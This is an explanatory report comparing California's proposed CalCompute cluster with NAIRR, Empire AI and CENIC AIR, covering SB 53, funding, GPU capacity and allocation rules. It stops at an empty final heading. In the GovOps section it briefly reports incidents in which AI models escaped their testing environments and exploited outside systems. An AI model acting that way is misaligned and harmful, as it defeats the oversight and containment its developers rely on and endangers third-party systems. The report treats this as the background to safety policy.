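# CalCompute compared with NAIRR, Empire AI and other public AI computing programmes

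## CalCompute: what the law asks for and what exists

CalCompute is a proposed public computing cluster for artificial intelligence in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets out its aims and the body that should plan it. As of early December 2026, the state has not funded the project, and no hardware exists.

Public compute is processing capacity that a government pays for or arranges and then offers to users it selects for public purposes. It is meant to address the cost of training, running and testing AI models, which is done mostly on one kind of chip, the GPU. Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) reports that companies such as Meta, Microsoft and xAI have bought hundreds of thousands or even millions of GPUs. Many of the founding ideas in AI came out of universities, but recent gains came from making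 models bigger, and only a handful of companies can now afford to build and study frontier models, the most capable of their time. Advocates of public compute argue that useful research goes undone for lack of chips, and that people outside the companies should be able to examine what the companies make.

Public machines use different chips, so bare GPU counts mislead. A common remedy is to convert them to H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip:

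H100-equivalents = number of chips × (16-bit speed of the chip ÷ 16-bit speed of an H100)

Nvidia rates the main server version of the H100 at about 989 teraFLOPS (trillion operations a second) and the older A100 at 312, so 1,000 A100s come to about 315 H100-equivalents. The count depends on which version of the H100 is used. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a campaign group, equates 3.77 exaFLOPS with about 5,000 H100s, which implies 754 teraFLOPS a chip. That fits the slower plug-in version. The same total equals about 3,800 of the server version. H100-equivalents also leave out memory, the speed of the network between chips, and the hours when users can access the machine.

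### From SB 1047 to SB 53

CalCompute first appeared in SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would mainly have regulated developers of the largest AI models, requiring them to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut their models down and submit to outside audits. The CalCompute cluster was a side provision, and its purpose changed as the bill moved through the Legislature. An early text of *SB 1047* would have required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster, with research into safe and secure AI as its "primary focus".

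A later version gave the job to a consortium within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which would have had to submit a framework to lawmakers by 1 January 2026. In that version, the California Legislature also replaced the focus on safety with a broader aim, AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". It made the CalCompute provisions operative only if a budget act funded them, a condition that would later stall the project.

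Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length his stated objection that the bill applied strict standards to large models regardless of how people used them. He was objecting to the bill's rules for developers, not to the CalCompute cluster.

This probably helped CalCompute to survive. When Wiener amended SB 53 in February 2025, the bill dealt only with CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The transparency duties for AI companies that the law is now known for came later, after a working group Newsom had convened published its final report in June 2025. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) still described the cluster as a means "to support AI research and safety testing", but the section that lawmakers passed does not mention testing. Newsom signed SB 53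 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

### What section 11546.8 requires

The CalCompute provisions, in section 11546.8 of the Government Code, establish a consortium within GovOps and give it one task, to develop a framework for creating the cluster. The framework must serve at least two aims: fostering research and innovation that benefits the public, and "expanding access to computational resources". The provisions mention safety only through the word "safe", the first of the four adjectives carried over from SB 1047.

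The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to place CalCompute within the University of California (UC) "to the extent possible", so it could be housed elsewhere. CalCompute must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", together with staff to run it and staff to train and support its users. The natural reading is that the state or the university has to own hardware, and that vouchers for commercial clouds would not be enough on their own. CalCompute could still offer vouchers as well, because the list of required elements is a minimum. Anyone proposing a deal with a technology company has to show that it meets both the ownership requirement and the preference for UC.

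The consortium would have 14 members, unpaid apart from expenses:

| Seats | Members | Appointing authority |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | UC, other public and private research institutions, national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Labour organisations whose workers AI affects | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups | Senate Rules Committee |

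The Secretary, who heads GovOps and belongs to the governor's administration, would therefore choose eight of the 14 members. No seats are reserved for startups, which are often mentioned in public discussion as likely users, or for organisations that test AI models for danger, though the Secretary could pick people from either group as technical experts.

By 1 January 2027 GovOps must send the Legislature the consortium's report, and the consortium then dissolves. The report has seven parts:

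- a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing that California already has
- the cost to the state of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of funding
- a governance structure and a plan for ongoing operation
- rules for use, including how to decide which users and projects get support
- an analysis of the state's technology workforce and fair routes into it
- a detailed description of any proposed partnerships, contracts or licences with bodies outside government
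- ways to give priority to the existing public sector workforce.

The law leaves the items on that list open, and they cover almost everything one would want to know about a public machine. It sets no target for the number of chips, no budget, no price for users and no rule on who may apply. It explicitly permits one funding source, private donations, which UC may accept if CalCompute ends up within the university. The section puts no limit on who may give, so an AI company could help pay for a machine on which researchers examine that company's models. The governance plan would have to deal with that.

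The last clause makes the whole section operative "only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure". Without an appropriation there are no appointments and, strictly speaking, no deadline. The state's register of required reports, the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, nevertheless lists the framework as due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the entry had no filing date and no report attached.

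An appropriation would only start the planning. Section 11546.8 does not require anyone to build a cluster, so after reading the framework, the Legislature would have to appropriate a second, much larger sum to build one.

The official cost estimates cover only the first step, the consortium and its report. GovOps told the Assembly Committee on Appropriations in 2025 that this step would cost $2.5 million, for expert contractors, infrastructure planning and staff, but could not supply a breakdown. The committee's own estimate ranged from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, plus perhaps a few tens of thousands at most for members' expenses. The committee also expected running CalCompute at UC to create cost pressures of an "unknown but potentially significant amount", which donations might partly offset. Its analysis does not estimate the cost of the machine itself.

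### A consortium without the state's money

CalCompute did not receive the $2.5 million. California's governor revises the January budget proposal each May, and the 2026 revision left CalCompute out, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). That month, the UC CalCompute Coalition was collecting nominations for all 14 seats on its website, where it told applicants that the seats could not be filled until lawmakers approved the funding.

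The campaigners then decided to do the work themselves. Daniel Romo, who directs what the group calls the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, told StateScoop that the group had been working with GovOps and already had the connections it needed. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," Romo said. The group includes researchers from seven California universities, some of them from Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute and the University of Southern California. Empire AI, New York's state-funded university computing initiative, also takes part.

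This volunteer consortium shares its name with the body in the statute but is separate from it. The Secretary, the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee did not choose its members. It has no appropriation, and no rule guarantees labour and consumer groups the six seats the statute gives them. The blessing Romo reports is informal and could not bring into force a section that takes effect only when funded. The group's work will be a proposal from a civic organisation, which GovOps may pass on and legislators may find useful. It cannot discharge the duty in section 11546.8, because that duty has not begun.

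The group has not always kept this distinction clear. In an appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for research and charitable projects, it describes itself as a nonprofit organisation and "not a government agency", but it also calls itself simply CalCompute, refers to "our report" as due to the Legislature, and claims "the mandate" to change the field. A donor skimming the appeal could easily mistake the group for a state body.

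The appeal is for $13,700, about half of one per cent of the GovOps estimate. Of this, $3,700 would pay for language models to help with reading, summarising and drafting. The other $10,000 would rent compute for benchmarking models, reproducing published results and testing how well openly released models resist misuse, with some access for outside researchers who have none. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the volunteers, because GovOps was budgeting for paid contractors and the appeal covers only tools. But costing a large computing facility is specialist work, and unpaid working groups seem unlikely to match a funded study on construction, power and maintenance.

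The timetable in the appeal scheduled the survey of existing machines and the cost analysis for September 2026, governance and rules for use for October, workforce and partnerships for December, and the finished report for 1 January 2027. On 1 December StateScoop said the report was still being prepared, and no appropriation had followed the May decision. CalCompute therefore has zero H100-equivalents of computing capacity, no state money, no owner and nobody to allocate time.

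### The GovOps report: a machine for testing AI

The GovOps report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November 2026, recommends establishing CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated resource. StateScoop reports that independent researchers would use it to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. This is close to the project's original purpose, the "primary focus" in the early draft of SB 1047.

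The recommendation is part of a much larger package in a report that Newsom ordered after a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also proposes powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

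Independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk, would do the testing. SB 813, a 2026 law, provides the framework for them, and California is to certify them by 2028, as Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. GovOps wants to fund CalCompute through a state surcharge on the fees developers would pay these organisations to assess their models.

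A good argument for the surcharge is that researchers would not have to rely on the company they are examining for resources, because developers would pay into a common fund and have no say over who draws on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors that companies select. Independent work is also expensive. Stan describes an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, into a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models, and OpenAI paid for them.

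A surcharge on verification fees, however, cannot raise much before there are certified verifiers. The size of the market also depends on whether lawmakers make verification mandatory, which the report recommends and the governor's office presents as new. At an assumed surcharge of 5 per cent, developers would have to spend $50 million a year on verification to raise $2.5 million, the amount GovOps estimated for planning alone. A surcharge looks better suited to covering running costs than to buying the first chips. The state would probably still need an appropriation, a loan or donors to buy those.

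A harder problem is that owning GPUs does not give access to a closed model. METR's bill was for tokens, and a public cluster could have replaced them only if the developer had handed over the model's weights, the numerical parameters it runs on. Researchers could use CalCompute straight away on models whose weights are public. For the most capable closed models, they would need either paid access through the developer or a legal right to install the weights on the public cluster, with enough security to prevent theft. These are the models that most worry GovOps, so CalCompute's value for safety testing depends heavily on the rules for access to them.

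Romo supports the recommendations but considers them too narrow. He told StateScoop that safety oversight is "such a small aspect of what we're talking about". He thinks people lack "some kind of sense of control over the private companies". The volunteer consortium is looking at universities, nonprofits and community organisations that cannot afford commercial AI services, and at ways to give communities more say in how the technology develops. The text of the statute favours Romo's broader view, since both of its stated aims concern public benefit and access.

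The two purposes can share a machine up to a point. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires tight security, a small number of vetted users and large blocks of time at short notice, often just before a company releases a model. Broad access requires simple applications, many small allocations and a lot of user support. Funding creates a similar conflict, because developers who pay a surcharge for safety testing will object if it ends up subsidising startups that compete with them. If the surcharge became the main source of funds, safety work would likely get priority, whatever the statute's aims. The part of the framework on rules for use would have to settle how much time each purpose gets, and GovOps and the volunteers seem to disagree most about that part.

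### The machines California already has

Sceptics can fairly ask why the state needs a new cluster, because California already has a shared system called CENIC AIR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, at UC San Diego, runs it with CENIC, the nonprofit that operates California's research and education network. In March 2026, CENIC AIR had 1,044 GPUs and 14,604 processor cores at more than 20 campuses (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). UC, California State University and the community colleges all take part. Each college buys and houses its own equipment, while CENIC and the centre handle operations, so a small campus can join without hiring its own specialists. CENIC AIR is the Californian part of the National Research Platform, which is free to academic researchers and students. Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses* gives an undated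 total of 1,465 GPUs from 82 institutions for the national platform.

Fresno State, the San Diego centre and the regional partnership F3 Innovate opened a supercomputing centre for food and agriculture in July 2026 (Haley, *Supercomputer Center launches at Fresno State*, 2026). The California Community Colleges are asking the state for $21 million in the next budget to develop a more independent AI network, at what their proposal calls a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions". UC is considering something similar, and California State University has begun talking to both about working together, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). A legislator could reasonably conclude that the campuses are building public compute themselves, and that spending $21 million on a system with students waiting to use it is less risky than funding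 a cluster with no price or owner.

The first reply is that many potential users have no obvious claim to the existing resources. CENIC AIR serves campuses and the Fresno centre serves one industry, which leaves out nonprofits, city governments and independent groups that test AI models. The volunteers emphasise this gap in their appeal, saying that researchers outside UC are at a disadvantage and may have to rent from private clouds. The college proposals are mostly for in-house alternatives to products like ChatGPT, rather than raw computing time for research. Commercial deals, such as the state's June 2026 contract for Anthropic's Claude at half price, don't provide that computing time either. The contract gives agencies a finished assistant but no way to retrain the model or examine its internals.

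CENIC AIR is also small. If all 1,044 of its GPUs were H100s, it would have roughly one per cent of the capacity of a company fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Its GPUs are spread over more than 20 sites, which suits many small jobs but not the training of a large model, because thousands of chips then have to exchange data constantly over very fast links.

The state may not have to start from nothing. Opening CENIC AIR to qualified outsiders and adding one large, secure site at San Diego or another UC campus would arguably satisfy the words "fully owned and hosted", and would draw on people who already know how to run such a system. Whether that would be enough depends on how much existing capacity is unused and who is being turned away, which is why the statute lists a survey of current infrastructure first among the report's seven parts. Romo's group is attempting that survey now and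 hopes to maintain it after January as an ongoing map of which institutions have computing capacity, which still need it and how they might share it.

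## NAIRR: a federal pool of public and donated computing

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers and teachers free computing time. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university science, leads it. NAIRR has no cluster of its own. Universities and national laboratories offer time on machines that federal agencies paid for, and technology companies donate cloud credits, software and access to their AI models. Romo's group hopes to see roughly this kind of sharing in California. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, which helps to run CENIC AIR, now leads the office that coordinates NAIRR.

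### From a task force to a pilot

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NSF and the White House science office to form a task force, which published its plan in January 2023. The plan would have cost $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion of that was for computing and data, in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the equipment current. The total also included $55 million to $65 million a year for a central operating body.

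CDO Magazine traces the pilot to President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Congress did not provide the money for it. NSF opened the pilot in January 2024, less than three months after the order. It could move that fast because agencies already had supercomputers and companies were willing to donate resources. The first 35 projects all went to federal systems, 27 to NSF-funded machines and eight to machines supported by the Department of Energy.

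The pilot served over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). By then, 14 other agencies and 28 private partners were contributing. A year later, the pilot had served about 900 teams and educators in all 50 states (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The number of individual users, which NSF gives only as "thousands of innovators and students", is larger because one allocation can cover a whole class.

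### How an allocation works

Applicants must apply through an eligible organisation based in the United States. A 2024 version of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists academic institutions; nonprofits; federal, state, local and tribal agencies; and startups and small businesses that hold federal grants. A Californian nonprofit that tests AI models can therefore already apply for free federal computing time, even though CENIC AIR would not serve it. This weakens one argument for CalCompute, although applying does not guarantee an allocation.

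Training slides from January 2026 by Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, set out the steps. The applicant writes a proposal of no more than three pages, which must have an AI component, and can submit it at any time. It covers the scientific goal, the computing needed, the support needed and the team's experience. Reviewers expect to see the arithmetic. In one worked example, an instructor has 150 students who each need a large GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks:

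150 students × 2 weeks × 10 hours = 3,000 GPU-hours

Jetstream2, a research cloud at Indiana University, charges 32 of its own units for each of those hours, so the instructor requests 96,000 units.

At least two reviewers assess each proposal in roughly monthly rounds. They judge whether it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start and whether the project needs NAIRR at all. A second committee, with a representative from every organisation that supplies resources, then matches successful proposals to machines or credits. It can give a project less than requested or move it to another system. Applicants hear within three months, and setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks. Successful applicants have 12 months to use their allocation and must make their results openly available.

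NAIRR's computing is free to users, but the programme does not fund their research, so applicants need their own money for salaries and other costs. This favours groups that already have grants. A small nonprofit may find it easier to get GPU time than to hire an engineer to use it.

The wait for a decision has grown since May 2024, when the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) said that requests submitted by the 15th would get a decision by the end of that month. A newer option gives a decision within two weeks, but it is meant for trial runs and covers only one resource for up to three months. Neither route suits the short-notice testing that GovOps has in mind for CalCompute.

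### How much computing, and whose

Dahan and colleagues list the federally supported machines with their chip counts. The table converts the Nvidia GPUs to H100-equivalents, using rated speeds of 150 teraFLOPS for the A40, 125 for the V100 and 89 for the RTX 5000.

| GPU | Where | Number, January 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, including Grace Hopper | Vista, DeltaAI, Expanse, Bridges-2, Anvil | 1,360 | 1,360 |
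| A100 | Delta, Jetstream2, Anvil, Lonestar6, PATh | 904 | 285 |
| A40 | Delta | 400 | 60 |
| V100 | Bridges-2, Expanse | 472 | 60 |
| RTX 5000 | Frontera | 360 | 30 |
| Total | | 3,496 | about 1,800 |

The total leaves out several machines with unusual processors, such as the Gaudi chips in San Diego's Voyager. It still overstates what NAIRR users can get, because other researchers use the same hardware and NSF's older ACCESS programme also allocates time on some of it. The chips are also scattered, and the largest group of H100s is the 608 in Vista, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin.

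Demand seems to be well above the pilot's supply. OpenMined's *One Year In*, an account by a nonprofit that donates privacy software to the pilot, mentions requests for 100 million GPU-hours. If all 3,496 GPUs ran without a break, they would supply about 31 million hours a year, so meeting those requests would take more than three years. OpenMined concludes instead that computing is available and that the real obstacle is access to private data. But the requests still suggest a shortage of chips, even though some people may have wanted company clouds or asked for more than they needed.

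The companies' share is much harder to measure, because their contributions come in different units. In January 2026 IBM, Microsoft and Voltage Park were offering cloud computing. Anthropic and OpenAI were among those offering access to AI models, and others gave specialised hardware or software licences. Granted AI, a grant-listing site, puts Microsoft's commitment at $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. At an assumed $4 an hour for an H100, that would buy 5 million hours, or about 570 H100s for one year. That is substantial next to 1,800 federal H100-equivalents, but the federal machines will remain after the credits are spent. Model access and software can't be converted this way, so a single ratio of public to private capacity would be misleading.

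### Does donated computing deepen dependence?

Critics object that in-kind contributions strengthen the companies whose power public compute is meant to offset. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two technology and society research groups, made a similar argument in 2021, while the task force was still working. Researchers who build their projects on one company's cloud have good reason to stay as paying customers when their credits run out, and the public is left with no hardware.

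Donors can also stop giving. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the offers from three of the six cloud providers, Nvidia, Amazon and Google, as "on pause".

A less obvious problem is that donors sit on the matching committee and see the proposals. A researcher who wants to use OpenAI's credits to look for faults in OpenAI's models must submit the plan to a committee that includes an OpenAI representative. Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can withhold their proposals from private partners, but this protects only research on models with public weights, not research on closed models.

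Defenders can point to speed and cost. A new public cluster takes years to fund and build, while the pilot was taking applications within months. Public GPUs also cannot replace donated access to closed models, as METR's token bill showed. A researcher with no budget is better off with conditional credits than with no access.

Both arguments are right about different parts of the pool. Donations have been a useful supplement, but NAIRR would be fragile if it depended on them. The number of teams served more than doubled between mid-2025 and mid-2026, probably in large part because of the federal machines, even though three large clouds were on pause for at least part of that time. For CalCompute, SB 53 requires a "fully owned and hosted" platform and treats outside partnerships as optional, whereas NAIRR's operator may not use its award to buy or run the machines researchers use.

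### What happened to the safety aims

The NAIRR pilot emphasised AI safety at the start. The theme of its first NSF call for proposals was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and fit with that theme was one of the selection criteria. The first 35 projects included studies of the safety and security of language models. In May 2024, the University of Rhode Island's list of subject areas still began with research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", before cancer treatment, infrastructure, manufacturing and climate.

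In one such project, doctoral students at the University of Utah used DeltaAI, a machine at the University of Illinois's supercomputing centre, NCSA, to test compressed language models for accuracy, reliability, robustness and trustworthiness (NCSA, 2024). Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, but the model can keep its scores on standard tests while getting worse in ways those tests don't detect. Work like this suits the federal machines well because it can use models with public weights.

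The emphasis on safety weakened after the change of administration in January 2025. The word "safety" does not appear in the six focus areas listed in the January 2026 slides. The nearest area combines AI methods for scientific discovery with better "interpretability, security and trust". Most of the others concern automation, simulation, sensitive data, open-source tools and training. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, is a central part of safety research, and the slides also list benchmarking models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of suitable work. A good safety proposal could therefore still win computing time in 2026, but it would compete in a programme now aimed mainly at using AI to speed up science. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the new Operations Center, told Bruch that the centre is aligned with the White House's Genesis Mission, which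 has the same aim.

### A permanent office with a small budget

Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. The change came with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended a lean, lasting operating capability. NSF invited proposals for one that September. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, made earlier in 2025 before the plan, NSF was still calling the pilot a "proof of concept" for a NAIRR that might follow.

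A year later NSF gave the award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The NAIRR Operations Center will receive $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force had wanted for an operating body. It has a year to replace the pilot's website and submit a plan for taking over applications and user support from the separately funded teams that run them now. The handover should be complete by about September 2028, when NSF will review the centre's performance. The centre cannot spend the money on research projects or competitions to choose new machines.

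Congress put $30 million into NAIRR for fiscal 2026, according to the University of Colorado's summary of the final spending bill. The task force's plan averages $433 million a year, more than 14 times as much. The gap in real resources is smaller because NSF had already paid for the existing supercomputers from other parts of its budget. But those machines age, and $30 million a year would not replace them nearly as fast as the task force proposed.

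NAIRR's next budget could be tighter. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes support for moving NAIRR beyond the pilot stage, but it would cut the agency's AI funding to $655 million, from $965 million in the fiscal 2025 plan. The administration wants to cut NSF's total budget by nearly 55 per cent. The House Appropriations Committee proposed a 20 per cent cut, to $7 billion, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The House later approved a stopgap bill to fund the government through 11 December, ExecutiveGov reports, so NAIRR's funding for the year may well remain undecided.

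NAIRR has no statute of its own, so it depends on yearly appropriations and on each administration's interest in it. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023 and again in 2025 to give the programme a firmer legal basis, but neither version had passed when NSF went ahead with the Operations Center. A bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). NAIRR would be a natural candidate for such a bill.

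In 2026 NSF announced $100 million for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which are supposed to work with NAIRR. According to West Virginia University's guidance for applicants, the grants pay for coordination, technical staff and training, but each consortium must find its own money for computing, storage and cloud services. A Californian consortium could apply for a grant to cover some of the staff and training that CalCompute would need, but not the computing hardware.

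## Empire AI: a state-funded machine shared by universities

Empire AI is a computing centre for artificial intelligence that New York State and a group of universities fund together. It is the closest parallel to CalCompute, but New York committed money before it had a design for the permanent machine, while SB 53 calls for a seven-part framework before California buys any chips. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the centre in January 2024, and the fiscal 2025 state budget put $275 million into it, according to *New York launches Empire AI consortium* (2024). Researchers started work on a donated system in October 2024, and a conceptual design for the permanent one followed in January 2025.

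### Who runs it and who paid

The Empire AI Consortium, a nonprofit corporation, buys and runs the machines. Its seven founding members are the State University of New York (SUNY), the City University of New York (CUNY), Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Flatiron Institute, a Simons Foundation research centre. Three more joined in 2025: the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester. The University at Buffalo, a SUNY campus, hosts the machines.

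Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, chairs the board. According to SUNY, the consortium's first interim executive director was Robert Harrison, whose institute at Stony Brook University had an endowment from Jim and Marilyn Simons.

Governor Hochul's office's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) puts the total funding at more than $500 million. The parts announced over the years come to about $540 million:

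| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| New York State, capital funding | up to $340 million |
| Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Rensselaer | $25 million each |
| Simons Foundation, for CUNY's share | $25 million |
| The three members that joined in 2025 | $50 million in total |
| SUNY, operating money over ten years | $25 million |

The state figure comes from the Central New York Business Journal and includes $90 million from the fiscal 2026 budget. The four universities' contributions come from the original proposal, as described in StateScoop's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*. SUNY (2024) reported the gift for CUNY, and Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* gives the last two amounts. The table leaves out the first machine, which the Simons Foundation donated, and support from the Secunda Family Foundation, which users must acknowledge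 in their papers.

Building the centre takes less than half of this money. HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), a study for the support group Friends of Empire AI, put construction and equipment for all three phases at $196 million between 2024 and 2027. The rest presumably covers electricity, staff and later generations of chips. CalCompute's planners would also need to budget for these costs, which a single appropriation for hardware would not cover.

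### Three phases

The first system, Alpha, opened in October 2024 with 104 H100s. Columbia University's guide for its researchers, *Empire AI*, says an upgrade in autumn 2025 brought Alpha to 144 H100s and 48 H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated 16-bit speed, so the system now has 192 H100-equivalents.

Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, approved $40 million for the second system, Beta, in June 2025. Beta was fully online in August 2026, about 13 months later, with more than 300 projects queued to use it. It has 288 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in four racks, plus 60 nodes of ordinary processors for preparing data and for other scientific computing. Nvidia rates the Blackwell chips in this type of system at about 2,500 teraFLOPS each:

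288 × (2,500 ÷ 989) ≈ 730 H100-equivalents

At that count, New York paid about $55,000 per H100-equivalent, apparently including storage and networking.

Empire AI advertises an 11-fold increase in AI training capacity over Alpha. Measured by 16-bit speed, the increase is sevenfold over the original Alpha and less than fourfold over the enlarged one. The 11-fold figure probably relies on Nvidia's claim that each chip in this system trains very large models four times as fast as an H100, since 288 ÷ 104 × 4 is about 11. Smaller jobs are unlikely to speed up that much.

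Gamma, the permanent centre, is behind schedule. In 2025 the consortium still expected to complete it in 2026. In August 2026 the governor's office gave a completion date of the end of 2027 and said that construction "continues". Officials broke ground on 19 November 2026, and UBNow's *Officials break ground on Empire AI's permanent home at UB* (2026) gives a completion date of late summer 2028. The 46,000-square-foot building will supply waste heat to the campus. In July Hochul paused some state permits for very large data centres, but the order exempts research facilities, including Empire AI.

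As of early December 2026, Empire AI has about 920 H100-equivalents running, all in Alpha and Beta. HR&A expected Gamma to be at least five times as capable as Alpha and Beta. If that means the two combined, Gamma would have around 4,600 H100-equivalents, but this is a projection made without a published chip count.

The delay results from funding the project before designing it. But donated hardware has given New York's researchers a working machine, Alpha, for two years, and by November 2025 Alpha had supported 139 projects. A state that waited for the finished design would have had no machine to offer until 2028.

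### Is it the most powerful academic computer in the country?

Hochul's office calls Beta "the most powerful academic research computer in the country", though in 2025 the consortium called it only one of the most powerful.

The stronger claim looks wrong on rated speed. The University of Florida planned 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips for HiPerGator 4.0, a system that HR&A lists alongside Alpha. At 2,250 teraFLOPS each, those chips equal about 1,150 H100s, more than 1.5 times Beta's total. The Texas Advanced Computing Center's Horizon, planned for 2026 with about 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, would be several times larger than either. Beta is larger than the biggest single group of H100s that NAIRR listed in January 2026, which had 608 chips. It is a large machine for a university system, and California's distributed CENIC AIR has nothing comparable.

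### How members share the time

The consortium measures use in service units. An hour on one GPU uses one unit on Alpha and two on Beta, and jobs in the priority queue use double. According to Columbia's guide, Alpha and Beta will supply 6.3 million units a year, with 700,000 for each institution. That is about 90 per cent of what the chips would yield if they ran continuously, which leaves a sensible margin for maintenance.

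The figures imply nine equal shares for ten members. The Flatiron Institute probably takes none, since it does not appear in HR&A's breakdown of projects. A member that spent its whole share on Beta could use 40 of the 288 GPUs all year.

Equal shares are simple, but they don't reflect differences in size and demand. SUNY has 64 campuses and seems to get the same share as Rensselaer, a single university. Columbia had 34 of the 139 projects in HR&A's count, and CUNY had 11.

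Each institution decides how to divide its own share. At Columbia, an approved project can initially request up to 2,000 units, enough for 1,000 hours on one Beta GPU or about 14 hours on a full rack of 72. Further requests are decided case by case. Projects that use up their allocation can still run jobs in a free queue, but the system interrupts those jobs when charged jobs arrive.

A unit costs 50 cents. Columbia pays half, so a first allocation costs a research group at most $500. This is far cheaper than a commercial cloud, although NAIRR charges its users nothing. If members used all 6.3 million units, the fees would bring in $3.15 million a year. Replacing Beta every five years would cost $8 million a year, so fees alone cannot sustain Empire AI.

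At Columbia, only people with full-time posts that qualify them to lead research projects can apply, so students and junior staff have to work through them. Universities outside the consortium, independent nonprofits, city agencies and startups cannot apply directly. A university could try to join, but membership is expensive. The founders each contributed $25 million, and the three newcomers are paying an average of almost $17 million.

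This is narrower than the original case for the project. In 2024 Hochul said that "researchers, public interest organizations, and small companies are being left behind" and that Empire AI would bridge the gap, according to Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence*. Companies were to benefit partly through university spinoffs. The consortium's current mission, as stated in Empire AI's *Who We Are*, mentions only academic researchers. The membership model is practical because the universities already know their applicants and can screen them without a new central office. But if California copied this model, CalCompute would not reach most of the people CENIC AIR already leaves out.

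### A centre for testing advanced AI

New York has also given Empire AI a role in AI safety. On 10 November 2026 Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, another SUNY campus. The center, officially abbreviated NYCAIRR, is unrelated to NAIRR. More than 80 scientists will take part from their home institutions and use Empire AI for computing. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia are interim co-directors.

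The centre will independently evaluate the safety and security of the most advanced models, and develop measurements and standards for doing so, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). It plans to recruit nationally in fields that include formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), hardware security, AI agents and biosecurity. It will also train AI safety experts, according to Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). Hochul argued that too much was at stake to "simply take AI companies at their word".

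The money comes from a $30 million gift that Secunda and other donors made in January 2026 and $25 million from SUNY, with further state support for operations and equipment. Secunda chairs the board of the computing consortium and also led the donors to the centre that will test models on the consortium's machines, which gives one person a lot of influence. This still seems less awkward than a gift from a company whose models the centre would examine, which SB 53 would allow in California.

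The centre's purpose seems to have grown during the year. Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* describes a hub for ethical AI research across the SUNY system. By November the centre was a statewide network with leaders from two private universities and a mandate to test frontier models. California's GovOps report proposed a similar use for CalCompute six days after the launch, but New York can start sooner because it already has the chips.

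### What a machine of this size can test

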